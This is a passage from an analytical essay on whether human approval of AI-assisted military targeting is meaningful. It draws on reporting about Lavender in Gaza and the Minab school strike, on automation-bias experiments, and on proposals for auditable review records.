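The best-known account of nominal approval in war is Abraham's (2024) *'Lavender'*, an article in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers described a system called Lavender that the army used in Gaza to mark suspected militants. They said it scored almost everyone in the territory from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. At one stage it had marked 37,000 people.

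According to these officers, the army manually checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war and found that Lavender was correct about 90% of the time. Commanders then let officers adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence or finding out why it had marked someone. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and the main check was that the target was male. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes an officer as saying he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

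At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it did not belong there. Checking that a target was male could reveal that the system had confused a man with a woman, but not that a man was a civilian.

The Israeli army denied this account, telling The Guardian that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that attacking it was lawful.

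The two accounts are partly compatible, because an army may require independent examinations that officers under pressure skip. One of Abraham's sources described constant demands from superiors for more targets. Computer records could settle much of the dispute if they show how long each officer kept a target's file open and which documents they read. Without such records, an investigator would have to choose between the word of anonymous officers and that of an official spokesperson.

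Even if the anonymous officers are right, investigators could still find out who approved the general use of the lists, what that person knew about the sample, and how many wrongly marked people seemed acceptable. But the officer who approved a particular man as a target could not tell the man's relatives why Lavender had marked him, because the officer had not asked.

### A strike that nobody could link to the software

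Investigators may not know whether a human was approving a machine's recommendation. On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing nearby. That month Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that machine-learning algorithms had helped identify the targets. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence.

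When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to the error, a spokesperson first replied that an internal investigation had found no indication that AI was used. The spokesperson then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 Moore had described. The second answer undermines the first, because a military that cannot tell how a strike's target was chosen can hardly rule out that software helped choose it.

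People presumably approved the strike on the car, so there was a human decision in the sense of the fourth premise. Yet the military could not say whether a person or an algorithm had first picked out the target. This would be easy to fix. Airwars reports that the US agency that analyses satellite imagery has since introduced a standard notice for intelligence products made with AI. If a similar notice were attached to each target and kept with the file, investigators would at least know whether they need to examine the software.

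### How readily people follow a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice, even when other evidence contradicts it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). The participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. After their first answers, some received advice that they were told came from either a human analyst or an AI system, and they could then change their answers.

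The effect depended on how much people knew about AI. Those with the least experience were slightly reluctant to accept its advice, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers behave the same way, a short training course might move them from distrusting AI to trusting it too much. But the participants were members of the public looking at pictures, and they faced no consequences for a wrong answer.

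Colin Holbrook and colleagues studied something closer to a decision to kill in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In two experiments, 558 people briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilian allies, and had to remember which was which when deciding whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot or a computer gave a second opinion, which was random. When it disagreed with them, participants reversed their judgment in 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70% in their first answers to about 50% in their final ones.

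One of these participants might sincerely tell an investigator that the machine had detected something the participant had missed, even though its advice was random. The researchers could tell how much harm the advice did only because they had saved each participant's first answer. An army that records only the final approval would not have that evidence.

In *Influence of AI Behavior on Human Moral Decisions, Agency, and Responsibility* (2025), Salatino and colleagues had military cadets play drone operators who decided whether to attack when enemies were present and bystanders might be at risk. The cadets worked without AI, with an AI that favoured attacking, and with one that favoured restraint. In the morally difficult cases, the AI's inclination influenced their decisions, and they reported feeling less responsible with either AI than without one. After a real attack, investigators would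 still find the operator's name on the approval, even if an AI had influenced the decision.

### Measuring the human share

Douer and Meyer try to measure how much a person contributes to such decisions. Their ResQu model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It asks how uncertain an observer would still be about the outcome after learning what the software had recommended, and divides this by the uncertainty beforehand:

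human share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Here Y is the software's classification, Z is whether an attack takes place, and H is entropy. The human share is 0 if the classification always predicts the outcome, and 1 if it doesn't help predict it at all.

Suppose that software examines 100 people and recommends attacking 20 of them, and that the officer never attacks anyone else.

| Recommendations the officer approves | Human share |
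|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 0% |
| 19 of 20 | 8% |
| 10 of 20 | 43% |

An officer who rejects one recommendation in twenty therefore determines about 8% of the outcome, although she has formally decided all twenty cases.

In Douer and Meyer's example, the human share depends mainly on how well the human and the software can each tell targets from non-targets. If the software is more than twice as good at this as the human, the human share falls below 20%. This assumes a perfectly rational operator who knows exactly how reliable the software is and so defers to it. The share rises if the operator and the designers disagree about how bad it is to hit the wrong person, since the operator then has reason to discount the software's advice.

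The model also gives the same share whether the operator must approve an attack or can only cancel it. Douer and Meyer ignore time pressure, under which the two arrangements would probably differ most. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that requiring a person's approval gives them more influence than letting them cancel.

The human share measures influence, which is different from investigability. An officer who tossed a coin over each of the 20 recommendations would have a share of about 43%, and investigators would learn nothing useful from her. Another officer might study the footage for every target, find that the software was right each time and write down why. Her share would be zero, yet her notes could be the best evidence in the file. A low share is a reason to look more closely at an approval, but it does not prove the approval was nominal.

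### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Airwars (2026) has identified at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Iranian officials first gave a toll of 168, and a local prosecutor later reduced it to 156.

American forces were using the Maven Smart System, software built by Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose targets and weapons. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as would once have been possible. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets. Neither source shows what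 Maven did with the school.

Maven is a decision-support system, so people approved the targets. That approval can be very brief. According to Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Palantir representatives said in May that parts of the company's platform can be automated so far that a human only approves the target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier gave this approval through a phone or tablet. There is no evidence that anyone approved the strike on the school in this way.

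Outdated information most likely caused the error. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and pointed to old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Washington Post (2026) also reported a probable intelligence error on the target list. The military believed the site was part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* observes that reviewers who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target.

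Human approval can fail in the same way whether a machine or another person made the target list. A reviewer who checks a target against the database it came from has no independent information, however long she takes. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, which is a legal failing whether or not software was involved.

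CNN reported in July, citing three anonymous sources, that the target database contained alerts that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was badly out of date, and that senior commanders ignored these alerts for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relies on the same sources, so it does not independently confirm their account. If the sources are right, investigators could use the alerts to ask particular commanders why they went ahead, which is far more useful than asking whether they trusted the software.

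The companies' statements do not establish what role AI played in the strike. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), and its UK head has said that armed forces decide how to use the software. Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model made by Anthropic, at the time. The New York Times reported that Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. His first statement describes how the system is supposed to work, so it does not show what the person who approved this target had examined.

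The military has had many of the means to investigate. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. In March the Pentagon announced an investigation led by a general from outside Central Command, which had directed the strikes. Investigators interviewed service members involved, and lawmakers say the general submitted a first version of the report in April.

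The results then stayed with Central Command. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, CNN's Cohen cites sources who said it had "locked down" the interviews so that only a handful of officers could read them, and that by early July nobody had ordered the usual full review of the intelligence. An official replied that the independent investigation replaced that review, and that the report needed more work because the failures went back years and involved several layers. President Trump said he doubted there could be a conclusive report. Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reports that lawmakers again demanded the findings on 13 July. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) says the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November.

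Le Poidevin (2026), in *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, reports that a UN fact-finding mission had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was behind the strikes on the school and a sports facility, and that both were war crimes. This finding identifies the state, but the Pentagon's interviews remain the most obvious source for what the people who approved the target knew.

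Because humans made the decisions, the military's investigators had people to question, as the fourth premise predicts. But the decisions were spread across many people. An analyst entered the site in a database, others kept it there, commanders approved it and a crew launched the missiles. Each of them could say that they relied on the person before them. Humans may have made the decision at every step without anyone looking at a recent picture of the school.

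### Making approval real

Defenders of human control can reply that these failures come from bad procedure, which armies could fix by setting a minimum review time, requiring written reasons, testing reviewers with false targets and monitoring how often they refuse.

A minimum review time is easy to enforce and would require few staff. At five minutes per target, eleven officers could review 1,000 targets in one shift, and twenty officers could review the 37,000 names on Lavender's list in about four weeks. The rule would be unworkable against an incoming missile, but few people want a human to approve each interception anyway. Its weakness is that an officer can let the five minutes pass without thinking about the target, and the log would record only that she waited.

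Written reasons come closest to what investigators need, provided the officer writes them before the attack. Officers will soon fill a free-text box with copied phrases, so specific questions work better, such as what the officer saw the person doing, which source other than the software supports the attack, and when the newest image was taken. At Minab, somebody answering the last question would have had to find a recent image or enter a date several years in the past.

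Armies could also insert false targets that a careful reviewer should reject, such as a known clinic labelled as a command post. Airport security services similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and record whether the screener notices. The tests may also keep reviewers alert. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) that imitated baggage screening, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Errors in a good targeting system would also be rare, so reviewers would tend to miss them.

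Investigators could use the test results to judge how reliable an officer's approvals were. If she had caught 12 of 20 false targets, they would know that she did not approve every target but could not be relied on to catch mistakes, although with so few tests her true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. They would not know whether she was paying attention on the night of the killing. The army would also need to make very sure that nobody could fire at a false target, since the strike might hit a real clinic.

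Refusal rates are easy to collect but also easy to misread. An officer who never refuses a target the software recommends may be careless, or the software may be excellent. If her superiors demand more refusals, she can reject a few targets at random. The rate becomes informative when the army knows how often the software is wrong. If 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong and the officer refuses only one, she has approved at least nine wrong ones.

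These measures make an officer's conduct easier to audit, but her reasons remain partly hidden. People can sincerely give reasons that did not cause their choices. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) asked 120 people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the switches. When they didn't notice, they explained a choice they had not made, and some cited features that only the rejected face had. An officer could likewise write a sincere justification for a recommendation she had simply accepted.

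A better safeguard is to hide the recommendation until the officer has recorded her own judgment, as participants did in the experiments by Horowitz and Kahn and by Holbrook. Investigators could then see what she thought of the raw images, what the software recommended, and whether she changed her mind. This would slow the work, and it is impossible when the software has to search thousands of hours of video before a person can look at anything. In that case, the army could still show the officer the relevant footage without the label or the score.

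An army that did all this would be saving the images the officer saw, the times, the software's output and her reasons. An auditable weapon would have to log much of the same information. A state that chose the human option in the fourth premise would therefore still have to keep records, though investigators would also have a witness to question about them. If the army held the only copy, it could withhold these records just as it could withhold a weapon's log. If the commanders in the Minab case had written down their reasons, Central Command could have withheld those along with the interviews.
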